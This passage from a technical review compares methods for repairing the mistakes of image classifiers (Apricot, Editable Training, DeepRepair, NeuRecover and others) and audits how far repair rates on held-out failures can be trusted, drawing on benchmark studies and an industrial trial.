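| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 71.70% | over 1.2 million | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

UTKFace contains faces in two classes, and CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey pictures. Each dataset's original test set is split in half, with one half used for repair and the other for testing. Unlike a collection made up only of failures, the repair half includes pictures that the network already classifies correctly.

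The ImageNet split is less clean because You et al. drew the validation images from the training set and started from a pretrained network, which had presumably already learned from those images. Accuracy on the validation images is therefore a poor guide to which version of the network will do best on new images. This may have led to worse choices of version, but it doesn't inflate the final ImageNet scores, because the test images stayed separate.

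### Apricot and Editable Training

Two of the 16 methods need more introduction, since one gave the study's most striking success and the other its clearest trade-off.

Zhang and Chan (2019), in *Apricot*, start from the idea that copies of a network trained on different parts of the training data make different mistakes, and that comparing their weights can show which way to move the original's. Apricot works as follows:

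1. It trains a set of copies, each on a random subset of the training data. You and colleagues used 20. In the later description in *Plum*, each copy then trains briefly on all the data.
2. For a training picture that the original network gets wrong, it separates the copies that get the picture right from those that get it wrong.
3. It averages the weights of each group, layer by layer, and adjusts the original. If L is a layer's weights, A the average of the successful copies and B the average of the others, the fullest version of the rule replaces L with L + αA − βB, where α and β are small step sizes.
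4. It trains the adjusted network further on the original training data, then repeats the process.

When α equals β, the rule moves L along the difference A − B, from the copies that fail towards those that succeed. Apricot learns only from mistakes on the training data, so an operator doesn't need to collect failures. But it can't learn from a failure condition absent from that data, such as haze in the cat and dog example. Zhang and Chan reported accuracy gains of 0.35% to 2.81% on five networks, averaging 1.45%.

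Editable Training prepares a network for later corrections. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, wanted to correct a single mistake with a few gradient steps without disturbing other answers. They train the network with this loss:

L = L_base + c_edit × L_edit + c_loc × L_loc

L_base is the ordinary loss. During training, the method repeatedly makes a trial edit, taking up to ten gradient steps to make the network assign a particular label to a picture. L_edit is positive if the edited network still scores another label higher. L_loc measures side effects as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's predictions on ordinary pictures before and after the edit. The two constants set how much L_edit and L_loc count. Training adjusts the weights from which the edits start, so that later edits succeed with small side effects.

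On CIFAR-10, a single edit to a normally trained ResNet-18 changed its test error by an average of 1.77 points with the best of the editing rules compared. Editable Training reduced this change to 0.86 points and left the network's error before any edit at 6.3%. When the mistakes to be corrected were natural adversarial examples, a single edit changed an ImageNet network's error by 4.54 points without Editable Training and 0.15 points with it. Some of that improvement came from the further training itself, since an edit changed the error by 1.62 points in a control network trained only to imitate the original's outputs.

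These results mainly cover one edit at a time, while You and colleagues judged the method by how many failures it corrects across a whole test set. That standard is much harder to meet, and it is not quite the one Sinitsin and colleagues were aiming for.

### What the repairs fixed and broke

The comparison covers 63 of the 80 combinations of method and dataset. The rest are missing because some methods require a particular network design or a history of earlier versions, some crashed, and You and colleagues excluded any repair that cut accuracy by more than 10%. The averages below are relative changes in accuracy, so a rise from 80% to 80.8% counts as 1%.

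| What the method changes | Usable combinations | Accuracy change | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 25 of 30 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layers | 6 of 10 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | 32 of 40 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

You et al. conclude that whole-network methods are the most effective. That seems right for repair rate, but their average accuracy gain of 0.17% is not robust. HUDD's gain of about 5% on CIFAR-10S is large enough to account for all of it if each combination of method and dataset counts equally. The table also omits repairs that cut accuracy by more than 10%, and all five came from whole-network methods: Editable Training on three datasets, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet. Entering each as a loss of exactly 10% would turn the average gain into a loss of about 1.5%, worse than either of the other groups. An operator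 who tests the repaired network before release would catch such a loss, but only after doing the repair.

The layer group's average rests on six combinations, none of them on ImageNet, so the groups didn't face the same tests either.

A repair corrected more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 combinations. Whole-network repairs did this in 10 of 25 combinations, compared with 1 of 38 for the other two groups together. This difference is better evidence for whole-network repair than the average accuracy.

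A method can have a high repair rate and still barely improve accuracy. In one case, Editable Training corrected 36.49% of the failures but broke 12.39% of all test inputs. The size of the second figure identifies the dataset as CIFAR-10S, where the original network misclassified 34.46% of the images. The repair therefore corrected about 12.6% of all images and broke about 12.4%. GenMuNN caused almost no regressions because it corrected nothing on four of the five datasets, despite running for more than two days on one of them.

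### Checking the repair rates

The repair rates in You et al. are shares of the failures, although the paper's printed formula divides by the number of all test inputs. Sohn et al., whom they cite for the measure, divide by the number of failures.

The accuracy identity confirms this reading for Apricot, whose reported repair rate on MNIST was over 70%. Apricot raised accuracy by a relative 1.18%, or 1.16 percentage points, with a negative flip rate of 0.39%. It must therefore have corrected 1.16 + 0.39 = 1.55% of all test pictures, which is 74% of the 2.1% that were originally wrong. In a test set of 5,000, this means it corrected about 77 of the 105 failures and introduced about 20 new mistakes.

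This is by far the best repair in the study, but LeNet-5 started at 97.90% accuracy, which left a lot of room for easy improvement. In an earlier comparison, *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022), Apricot added only 0.06 points to the accuracy of an MNIST network that started at 99.45%. Much of Apricot's success in the newer study may come from completing the training of a network whose training had ended too early, as seemed likely for DeepRepair and HUDD in their own experiments.

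### FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and Arachne

These four methods performed well, or at least respectably, in their designers' tests. Here they changed much less:

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST repair rate | CIFAR-10S accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.90% | – | 65.54% |
| FSGMix | 98.05% | 17.78% | 65.64% |
| DeepRepair | 98.01% | 22.54% | 65.53% |
| HUDD | 98.63% | at least 35% | about 69% |
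| Arachne | 97.75% | 12.70% | 65.39% |

By the identity, HUDD must have corrected at least 35% of the errors to gain 0.73 points. FSGMix and DeepRepair differ by five images out of 105 on MNIST, which is less than the usual variation between DeepRepair runs.

HUDD had the best accuracy of the four on both datasets, but it lowered accuracy on UTKFace from 90.33% to 89.93%. FSGMix was the only one that never lowered accuracy, though on CIFAR-10 this was because it changed very few predictions. Its accuracy there rose by 0.03 points and its negative flip rate was 0.01%, which means it corrected about two of the 689 failures.

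DeepRepair corrected 2.81% of the CIFAR-10 failures, against averages of 55% to 70% in Yu and colleagues' own experiments. Leakage can't explain a gap that wide. Yu and colleagues collected failures that shared one corruption, while the failures here are ordinary mistakes on clean pictures. They have no common fog or grain for DeepRepair to copy, so its restyled training pictures look much like the originals. The new result shows that DeepRepair does little for scattered mistakes, but not how well it does against fog when nobody selects on test data.

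Arachne's original evaluation also used random failures, and the method corrected 10.8% of those in its CIFAR-10 repair set. In the independent comparison, it corrected 5.42% of unseen failures, about 37 images. Accuracy stayed at 86.21%, so it introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

### Do larger networks resist repair?

You et al. find that repairs become less effective as networks grow. Their main example is Apricot, whose repair rate fell from over 70% on MNIST to about 37% on CIFAR-10 (implied by its accuracy and negative flip rate) and 2.62% on CIFAR-10S. On ImageNet, Apricot ruined the network. Arachne's repair rate fell from 12.70% on MNIST to 0.34% on ImageNet, where it corrected about 24 of 7,075 failures.

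FSGMix doesn't fit the pattern. On ImageNet, its accuracy rose by 0.23% and its negative flip rate was 3.51%, which implies that it corrected about 13% of the failures, far more than on CIFAR-10. But the number of correct answers it broke was nearly as large. You et al. do recommend FSGMix and DeepRepair for large networks, because methods of this type corrected more ImageNet failures than the neuron searches did and didn't lower accuracy.

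The effect of network size is also hard to separate from the other differences between the five tests. The ImageNet test uses the largest network, but it also has 1,000 classes, so its repair data has only 25 pictures per class, about seven of them failures. A method might do better on the same network with more pictures or fewer classes.

The results of Song and colleagues suggest that the starting accuracy matters a great deal. They repaired three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and three of the same designs trained on CIFAR-100, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

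| Network | CIFAR-10, before | Apricot | DeepRepair | CIFAR-100, before | Apricot | DeepRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.05% | −2.65 | +0.50 | 46.84% | +9.02 | +10.91 |
| ResNet-34 | 91.34% | −0.38 | −1.27 | 44.16% | +13.74 | +21.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.42% | −3.40 | −4.14 | 47.36% | +11.15 | +20.32 |

The same network designs lost accuracy in five of six repairs on CIFAR-10 and gained a lot in all six on CIFAR-100. ResNets can do much better than 47% on CIFAR-100, so these networks were probably undertrained, and the extra training included in both methods may explain the gains. Undertraining can't fully explain the results, however, because Apricot did badly on CIFAR-10S in the later study even though that network classified only two thirds of the images correctly.

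*Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) is a related comparison of tools that correct faults in a network's design, tested on both real developers' mistakes and artificial ones. A random baseline did about as well as the specialised tools and sometimes better, and every technique failed on the larger, more complicated models.

### Robustness, fairness and running time

You and colleagues measured robustness by how often adversarial noise fools the repaired network. Their printed formula again counts only pictures the network normally gets right but divides by all test inputs, so the result could not exceed the network's accuracy. Yet the attack success rates on ImageNet are above 80%, while accuracy is around 72%. These rates, too, must be shares of a smaller group, probably the correctly classified pictures.

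Apricot and Editable Training did best against attacks. Attacks on the MNIST network succeeded 23% of the time after repair with Apricot and 16% with Editable Training, compared with around 80% for most other methods. HUDD, which had some of the best accuracy gains, made networks easier to fool on every dataset. You et al. suspect that it overfits to the small number of failures it learns from. They did not test fog, blur or other natural corruptions, so the robustness results apply mainly to deliberate attacks.

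The fairness measure used by You and colleagues compares true and false positive rates between two groups, defined by race on UTKFace and by colour or grey images on CIFAR-10S. Most repairs changed it little. INNER, which adjusts neurons so that the features of failures resemble those of correct predictions, narrowed the gap on UTKFace by 33.66%. The absolute change was small, from 0.0202 to 0.0134, on a test set of fewer than 2,000 faces. 3M-DNN had the worst result, widening the gap by 44.06%, which You and colleagues blame on its focus on a few local inputs, mostly from particular classes.

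Running times differed by a factor of thousands on the same machine:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | 13 h 46 min | 227 h 7 min | accuracy collapsed |
| Editable Training | 78 h 16 min | accuracy collapsed | accuracy collapsed |
| DeepRepair | 1 h 10 min | 4 h 23 min | 35 h 22 min |
| FSGMix | 9 min | 13 min | 25 h 32 min |
| HUDD | 1 min | 6 h 46 min | 12 h 6 min |
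| Arachne | 1 min | 19 min | 7 h 41 min |
| 3M-DNN | 17 s | 49 s | ran out of memory |

Apricot is slow because it has to train its 20 copies first. An operator with more than nine days of computing time for a CIFAR-10 network could instead train several new networks from scratch and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. The study doesn't include that alternative.

### Combining the old and new networks

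An operator who still has the original network can run it alongside the repaired one and combine their predictions. You et al. tried five ways of doing this. Soft voting averages the two networks' class probabilities. Hard voting uses the label both networks agree on, or the more confident network's label if they disagree. The other three methods first estimate how far to trust each network. One adds noise to the image, another randomly switches off neurons, and the third uses labelled examples to put both networks' confidence on a comparable scale.

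They tried these on five repairs, one per dataset. They show the results for Apricot on UTKFace and report similar trends for the rest. Combining the networks reduced regressions, unfairness and vulnerability to attack compared with using the repaired network alone, and accuracy stayed relatively high.

They don't report the repair rate, but there is reason to expect that it fell. If accuracy stays the same and the negative flip rate drops, the repair rate must drop too, by the identity. Suppose the old network gives a hazy picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a dog, and the repaired one gives it a 60% probability of being a cat. Soft voting averages the two networks' probabilities, so "cat" gets 35% and the mistake returns. The failures most likely to return are those the old network was most confident about. Running both networks also roughly doubles the computation for every picture.

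Voting could be more useful between two repairs that correct different failures. You et al. found that Apricot and HybridRepair corrected mostly different images. They suggest combining such pairs but haven't tested this.

### Default settings, missing baselines and familiar data

A shared protocol is only fair if each method works as its designers intended. You et al. first reproduced each method's published results, then applied it to their own datasets, keeping the original settings where possible. For retraining methods that were new to a dataset, they searched for suitable settings. They also consulted some of the original researchers.

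Even so, the comparison may not have tested Editable Training fairly. Sinitsin and colleagues applied it to DenseNet-169 on ImageNet in under 48 hours on one GPU, and the network's error fell slightly, from 25.49% to 24.38%. In the comparison by You and colleagues, which used the closely related DenseNet-121, accuracy collapsed. The difference could come from the settings or from using the method to correct many failures at once. Either way, the collapse doesn't show that Editable Training is unsuitable for large networks.

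The 16 methods include neither plain fine-tuning nor further training on the original data alone. Both would have taken little effort to add. Without them, the results rank the published methods against each other, but an operator can't judge from them whether any method is worth the extra work. The random baseline's success in *Repairing DNN Architecture* suggests that these omissions matter.

The networks are also fairly old, and none is a vision transformer. Larger models pretrained on varied data may respond differently. For example, fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on a few hundred web photographs corrected most of the targeted failures.

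The most important limit for deployment is that the repair and test images are halves of one test set. Splitting the set prevents leakage, but both halves come from the same source and were collected in the same way, so the protocol does not test repairs under new conditions, such as a new scanner or a change of weather. The failures also have no known cause in common. Dividing the repair and test images by date would keep the four-way split and also test new conditions.

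## An audit of accuracy on held-out failures as a measure of repair

Many of the results so far depend on the repair rate on held-out failures. Qi and Wang examined how far one can trust that number. They repaired a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, using only yes/no questions about pictures and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two answers. Used this way, the model is similar to a two-class image classifier. Their findings about wrong labels, shared cues and the choice of test pictures should also apply to image classifiers, because the same problems can arise without language. The particular cues don't carry over, since many of them were in the wording of the questions, so with a classifier one has to look for cues in the pictures.

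### From failures to a repair

Qi and Wang built the repair in four steps:

1. They generated more than 2.5 million pairs of questions from the existing annotations of two photo collections. The questions in a pair concern the same picture and differ in one detail, so that one answer is "yes" and the other "no". For example, one pair asks whether there is exactly one toilet and whether there are exactly six. The questions cover the presence of objects, their colours, their positions, their number, and negated statements such as "there is no toaster". The model has to answer both questions correctly to get a pair right, so always answering "yes" scores zero.
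2. They ran the model on the pairs and collected its failures. It failed on about 22% of pairs overall, from 7% for counting to 54% for positions.
3. Three AI models from Anthropic, ByteDance and Google answered the questions from the picture, without seeing the stored labels. A pair stayed in the collection only if the majority agreed with the stored labels on both questions.
4. They fine-tuned the model on 12,000 of the remaining pairs, mixed equally with replay. Most of the replay examples used the original model's own responses as the correct answers.

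By the usual standard, the repair was excellent, since the repaired model answered 82.8% of the held-out failures correctly, compared with 10.0% for the original model under the same test wording.

### Wrong labels among the failures

Qi and Wang audited 100 failures, which one of them examined by hand before the AI checks. Only 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a stored label that the picture contradicted, and 18 were ambiguous. The same person also labelled pairs drawn whether or not the model had failed on them, and disagreed with the stored label on only 16.6% of those with clear answers.

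Even a few wrong labels can make up a large share of the collected failures. Suppose an operator has 10,000 labelled pictures, 200 of them with wrong labels, and a classifier that names the true class 95% of the time. It makes 490 mistakes on the 9,800 correctly labelled pictures. On the other 200, it names the true class about 190 times, but these answers count as failures because they don't match the labels. The 2% of pictures with wrong labels therefore account for 28% of the apparent failures. This share grows as the classifier improves, because it makes fewer real mistakes. At 99% accuracy, it would be two thirds.

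Ordinary image classifiers have the same problem. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes of a large vision transformer on a subset of ImageNet whose labels experts had already checked. In 298 of them (44%), the prediction was correct, the answer was unclear, or the label was faulty. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were obvious to a person, so the model still had real failures to repair.

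Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also examined the natural adversarial examples that several repair experiments have used. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes keeping only photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, so the whole dataset consists of failures. When two strong but dissimilar models agreed on an answer, their answer contradicted the dataset's label 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the same classes in the relabelled ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues treat the difference as a low estimate of the share of wrong labels. It could also be too high, because the two models may share more mistakes on photographs that are hard for classifiers in general.

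To measure the effect of wrong labels on a repair, Qi and Wang trained another copy of the model on 12,000 failures without the AI checks. It corrected 76.0% of the held-out failures, only 6.8 percentage points fewer than the copy trained on checked failures. They then tested both copies on an unconditioned test set of 747 pairs, drawn without regard to whether the original model failed. One of the researchers had labelled these pairs from the pictures alone. The original model scored 87.4%, the copy trained on checked failures 92.4%, and the copy trained on unchecked failures 80.8%. An operator who looked only at held-out failures could therefore have released a model less accurate than the original.

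Most of the damage was in negated questions about absent objects. If a picture contains no toaster, the right answer to "is there no toaster?" is "yes". The original model got 88.0% of such pairs right, and the copy trained on unchecked failures got 4.0%. The copy had learned to answer negated questions from their wording. None of the five benchmarks the researchers used during development showed this.

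Favoring difficult examples can greatly reduce an image classifier's accuracy when labels are unreliable. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, drawing a large batch at each step and using only the 10% of examples with the highest loss. With clean labels, the network reached 90% accuracy, compared with 87% under random selection. With 10% of the labels changed at random, it reached only 28%, compared with 85% under random selection. This selection is harsher than a repair because it starts from an untrained network and repeats at every step, but both favor mislabeled examples.

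One solution was to subtract the loss that a second network, trained on separate data, gives an example from the loss that the network being trained gives it. If both networks assign the label a low probability, the difference is small and the example is less likely to enter the batch. This method reached 91% with the changed labels. An operator could similarly use a second network to choose which failures a person should recheck.

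The AI checks in Qi and Wang's pipeline kept only a third of the 45,430 failures they examined. On the 100 hand-checked failures, they rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but also 15 of the 45 real errors. These numbers may overstate the checks' accuracy, since the researchers calibrated the checks on the same 100 failures. The original model's confidence was much worse at identifying wrong labels, with a ROC-AUC of 0.76.

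A clinic with 200 failures has too few to throw away a third of the real ones, so it would do better to have a person review the disagreements. Volkov and colleagues found that trained people working with AI predictions produced better labels than the people or the AI did alone. When the people disagreed with GPT-4o on difficult pictures, they ended up accepting its answer about half the time.

### Cues that held-out failures share

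Qi and Wang also trained simple classifiers on only the text of the questions in the repair set. These classifiers got both answers right on 73.2% of the held-out failure pairs without using the pictures. A model could therefore reach a high repair rate without getting any better at interpreting pictures.

The repaired model had learned some of these cues. When the researchers replaced every picture with a black rectangle, it still answered 47.5% of the held-out failures correctly, compared with 1.9% for the original model. The table compares these scores with accuracy on the unconditioned test set:

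| Question type | Held-out failures repaired | Same failures, black picture | Unconditioned test, before repair | Unconditioned test, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an object | 76.3% | 30.3% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Colour | 66.1% | 38.3% | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| Position | 93.0% | 28.8% | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Counting | 90.0% | 76.6% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Negation | 88.9% | 63.7% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
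| All types | 82.8% | 47.5% | 87.4% | 92.4% |

Position, counting and negation all have repair rates around 90%, but the repairs differ greatly. Position accuracy improved greatly on the unconditioned test. It rose from 70.8% to 97.5% even on the pairs that the text-only classifiers got wrong, so the model must have been using the pictures. Counting accuracy hardly changed, since the original model was already nearly perfect. Many counting failures were also easy to solve from grammar, because the generated text used the singular only for one object.

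The repair made the model worse at negation. Of the 300 held-out negation failures, 281 were about objects present in the picture, and the training failures were similarly lopsided. The unconditioned test had equal numbers of present and absent objects. On that test, accuracy after the repair rose from 89.3% to 93.6% for present objects but fell from 88.0% to 65.9% for absent ones. The model had partly learned to give the answer that suits a present object, much as the toy classifier learned to answer "cat" in haze. The held-out failures included too few absent objects to show this drop in accuracy.

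Across all types, the repair corrected 73.8% of the original model's errors on the unconditioned test and made 4.9% of its correct answers wrong. By the accuracy identity, this added 9.3 points of accuracy and removed 4.3, for a net gain of 5.0. The headline repair rate of 82.8% was therefore 9.0 points too high, a moderate overestimate. Reading the 88.9% for negation as an improvement in negation would have been a more serious mistake.

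Failures of image classifiers share cues too. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, using data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. They then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embedding of each picture to predict which faces the age classifier would get wrong. Old women and young men made up 33% of the faces but 89% of those the linear classifier flagged as likely mistakes. Splitting such failures at random will leave the same cue in both the repair set and the held-out failures.

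A network can sometimes classify an image from its background alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, removed the objects from ImageNet pictures and trained networks on what was left. These networks scored around 40% to 50% on nine broad classes, even when tested on the original pictures, while guessing would give 11%. A similar network trained only on the backgrounds of a repair set would complement the text-only classifiers. If it classifies half of the held-out failures correctly, a repair rate of 60% is weaker evidence of repair than it appears.

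An even simpler baseline ignores the image and uses only the old network's wrong prediction. If most of the repair-set images that the network misclassified as "dog" are cats, the baseline predicts "cat" for every held-out image that the network misclassified as "dog". With two classes, as in Henn and colleagues' tissue task, this baseline is always right.

### Does it help to choose failures?

Collecting failures takes work, so Qi and Wang trained another copy on 12,000 randomly drawn pairs that had passed the same AI checks. The original model failed on about 23% of these pairs. On the final set of held-out failures, this copy's repair rate was 74.8%, compared with 83.3% for the copy trained only on failures. On the unconditioned test, their accuracies were 92.0% and 92.8%, respectively. Training only on failures thus raised the repair rate by 8.5 points but accuracy on the unconditioned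 test by only 0.8 points (95% interval −0.8 to 2.5).

The comparison uses one training run of each kind, so the 0.8 difference could easily be zero or somewhat larger. The copy trained on random pairs kept the original model's 96% accuracy on whether an object of some kind was absent, while the failure-trained copy fell to 72%. But on negated statements about the positions of absent objects, which the random-pair copy had hardly seen in training, its accuracy fell from 72% to 16%. Each of these percentages comes from only 25 pairs.

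The source of the examples mattered far more than whether the original model had failed on them. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on VisMin, another set of examples with small differences, which they converted to the same yes/no format. This copy repaired only 27.0% of the held-out failures. Training on random pairs from the same generator as the test achieved most of the full repair.

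This result may not apply to a very accurate classifier. The original model failed on more than a fifth of the pairs, so a random sample of 12,000 contained over 2,700 failures. With a classifier that is 99% accurate, the same sample would contain about 120, and an operator would have to label about 100 pictures to find each failure.

Other studies give mixed support for fine-tuning on failures. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) compares fine-tuning the last layer on misclassified examples and on random ones. With misclassified examples, worst-group accuracy was 92.6% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, compared with 91.1% and 80.2% with random examples. Both differences are within the variation between runs. On two text datasets, choosing misclassified examples raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points on one and lowered it by 18 on the other.

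Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, compared several ways to choose pictures for labelling to retrain object detectors. Choosing pictures with rare internal features collected more detector errors than their own method did, but the retrained detector was less accurate. Random selection was at most about 0.6 points behind their method in the four main comparisons, and slightly ahead in one.

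The benefit of training on failures may depend on the type of failure. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) reports that, in experiments with language models, training on failures that the model could solve within several attempts helped more than repeating solved problems. Adding failures that the model never solved gave no clear gain. One suggested reason is that wrong labels are more common among the hardest failures.

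Training on chosen failures seems to improve accuracy on the targeted problem without adding much to average accuracy. When Jain and colleagues used predicted failures to choose extra training pictures for CIFAR-100, accuracy on rare subclasses rose more than with random pictures, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. An operator may want exactly this, for example if the rare subclass is a dangerous tumour. If the aim is just higher average accuracy, a random sample of new pictures with good labels may do as well.

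### Damage outside the repaired task

Qi and Wang also tested the model on tasks that the repair hadn't targeted. In one, the model had to choose which of two pictures, differing in a single spatial relation, matched a caption. Each pair had two opposite captions, and the original model chose correctly for both in 74.3% of cases. After the repair, this fell to 49.6%, averaged over five training runs. The original model had described both pictures before choosing, but the repaired one just answered "first" or "second", often naming the same picture for both captions.

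The failures in the repair set weren't necessary for this damage, since a copy trained only on the replay examples fell to 48.4%. Replay largely prevented losses on several single-picture tests, but it contained no two-picture questions. Asking the repaired model to describe the pictures first recovered 10.7 points on average. Adding two-picture examples to the replay recovered 12.4 points on average, though individual runs ranged from 2.6 to 28.9.

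An image classifier may have uses besides naming the top class. A hospital might use its probabilities to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, or another program might use its internal features to search for similar pictures. Fine-tuning can damage these uses while accuracy stays the same, and replaying old labelled pictures protects them only if the training loss reflects what they depend on.

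The spatial repair looked less successful when tested with new wording and new photographs. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the repaired model's accuracy on unconditioned position pairs from 96.8% to 87.3%, still far above the original model's 62.0% on the same wording. On a separate set of photographs of household objects, the original model answered both questions correctly for 84.5% of the pictures with one object under another, compared with 26.4% for the repaired model. The repaired model correctly answered that the object was under the other one, but often also answered that it was on the other one.

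The repaired model could still tell these positions apart. Given four captions to choose from, it picked the right one for every "under" photograph. It also answered yes/no questions correctly when they used "below" and "above", the words in the repair set. A comparable fault in a classifier might be a shift in scores that keeps the pictures in the same order but puts too many of them on the wrong side of a decision threshold. This is worth checking for before another round of fine-tuning, because moving the threshold may be enough to fix it.

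### How far the results carry over

The study covers one model, and its repair changed only the language layers, leaving the part that processes images frozen. Fine-tuning an image classifier usually also changes how it extracts features, which could produce better repairs or different damage. The questions also came from templates, so their shared cues may be stronger than those in naturally collected failures.

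One researcher labelled both the audited failures and the unconditioned test, and no second person checked the labels. The researcher answered 200 of the questions twice and gave the same answer 194 times, which shows that the labelling was consistent but not that it was right. The main results average several training runs, but the random-pairs comparison and most tests of training settings use only one. The researchers designed the test on household objects after seeing their main results, but before running any model on it.

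These limits affect the exact numbers more than the warning about held-out failures. One example is enough to show that accuracy can fall even when the repair rate is 88.9%. How often this happens with image classifiers is unknown.

### A testing procedure for image classifiers

Qi and Wang used five kinds of test because each one misses something. Adapted to an image classifier, and assuming that a person has already checked the labels in the repair set, they could work as follows:

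1. **Development tests.** The operator uses these to choose the learning rate, the amount of replay and the stopping point. They serve the same purpose as the validation images in You and colleagues' four-way split, so their scores don't count as final evidence.
2. **Held-out failures.** The operator reports the repair rate beside the score of a baseline that sees only backgrounds or the old network's wrong answers. No photograph, patient or video sequence should appear in both the repair set and this test.
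3. **Failures without the object.** The operator covers the object in each held-out failure and runs the repaired classifier again. If it still gives many correct labels, it is relying on the surroundings. A covered object is an unusual input, so swapping backgrounds is a useful second check. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with pairs of pictures that show the same object in the same position, once on a background typical of its class and once on an unrelated one.
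4. **Unconditioned test set.** Someone who can't see either network's answers labels a random sample of pictures from normal use. The operator then compares the old and new networks on it and calculates the repair rate and the negative flip rate, both overall and for each important condition and class.
5. **Outside tests.** Before the repair, the operator chooses pictures from another source, such as a different camera or hospital, and any other tasks that use the network. They stay unused until the settings are final.

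Skipping the outside tests would be risky even with a good unconditioned test set. A single run without replay repaired 84.1% of held-out failures and scored 93.6% on the unconditioned test, slightly better than the main version on both. But on a separate object-presence benchmark, the model answered "yes" to 65.2% of the questions, up from 44.1% before the repair. Only two thirds of those "yes" answers were correct, compared with 92.4% before.

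The unconditioned test set also has to include enough rare cases. If fog appears in 2% of an operator's pictures, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 foggy ones, too few to measure a change of several percentage points. The operator can draw another 300 at random from all the foggy pictures, including those the old network got right, and report the result for fog separately. To estimate overall accuracy, the operator weights the foggy and clear results by how common each condition is in use.

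## Reports from companies and clinics that update models in use

Companies and clinics publish very little about how they repair image classifiers in use. Most of the public evidence comes from interviews and small trials, and most of the trials test models on stored images rather than in live use. These reports are useful because they cover what benchmarks leave out, such as which records a company has kept, what its customers will accept and which mistakes are most serious.

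### How NeuRecover uses the training history

In a safety-critical product, engineers have to investigate the model's remaining mistakes and explain why they are acceptable. Each regression adds to that work, even if overall accuracy has risen. Fujitsu researchers designed NeuRecover to reduce this extra work.

Like Arachne, NeuRecover searches for new values for selected weights. To select them, it compares the finished network with a copy saved before the last pass through the training data. It picks weights that changed a lot during that pass and strongly affect pictures the network used to classify correctly but now gets wrong. It then drops any that also strongly affect pictures the network used to get wrong but now classifies correctly.

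The method uses particle swarm optimisation to find new values. Its 200 candidate patches move through the possible values, each drawn towards the best values it has reached so far and the best that any candidate has reached.

In one experiment, *NeuRecover* compares three ways of repairing a CIFAR-10 network that mistakes cats for dogs. The network misclassified about 339 cats in a test set of 10,000 pictures. Converting the reported rates into pictures gives:

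| Method | Misclassified cats corrected | Correct answers broken, all classes | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.33 points |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.00 points |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +1.23 points |

NeuRecover caused far fewer regressions (correct answers that became wrong) than the other two methods, but it left about 95% of the misclassified cats uncorrected. Retraining gave the best accuracy and the most regressions. Some of those regressions probably occurred because the model was trained from scratch, since any new training run changes some predictions.

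### A trial on Fujitsu's car pictures

Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe a trial on a network that sorted car pictures into seven classes. Fujitsu had collected the 10,186 pictures with security applications in mind. Nobody had recorded the network's training history, so the team had to use a simplified method, NeuRecoverLite, which selects weights that strongly affect the failures but not the correctly classified pictures. Training history is rarely missing in benchmark experiments, because the experimenters usually train the network themselves.

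The team explains that many customers are not computing experts and may expect a neural network to meet the same requirements as conventional software. It therefore set two standards for a repair. The looser one requires that overall accuracy not fall. The stricter one requires that the repaired model not misclassify any picture in the group under repair that it previously classified correctly, but it allows new errors outside that group.

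Each group included images from more than one of the network's seven classes. One trial targeted partly hidden cars, and another targeted cars seen from the front or back. A third repeated the front-and-back repair but simulated drift by making these views rare in the training data and common in the repair data.

To discourage regressions, the team changed the score that guides the search. In simplified form, the new score is:

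fitness = share of failures corrected + α × share of correct pictures kept + loss terms

The original method divides each share by the loss, while the new one adds the loss as separate terms. One version leaves out the loss on correct pictures, because lowering that loss can easily raise the score without correcting anything. The printed formula has the loss ratios upside down, since it would reward a higher loss, while the text describes rewarding a lower one.

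The team mostly used values of α between 4 and 8. These are less strict than they sound, because the score compares shares of pictures rather than numbers of pictures. Suppose a network gets 950 pictures right and 50 wrong. Leaving the loss terms aside, an α of 6 makes correcting three failures (6% of the failures) worth slightly more than keeping nine correct pictures (0.95% of the correct ones), so the search could break nine pictures to correct three. Each picture would have equal weight only if α were 19.

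The team also tried an all-or-nothing rule, which sets a candidate's score to zero if it misclassifies even one of the sampled pictures that the model previously got right. Under this rule α no longer affects the ranking, because every candidate with a nonzero score classifies all of those pictures correctly. The drift trial used this rule with 500 sampled pictures, so a patch could still cause errors on pictures outside the sample.

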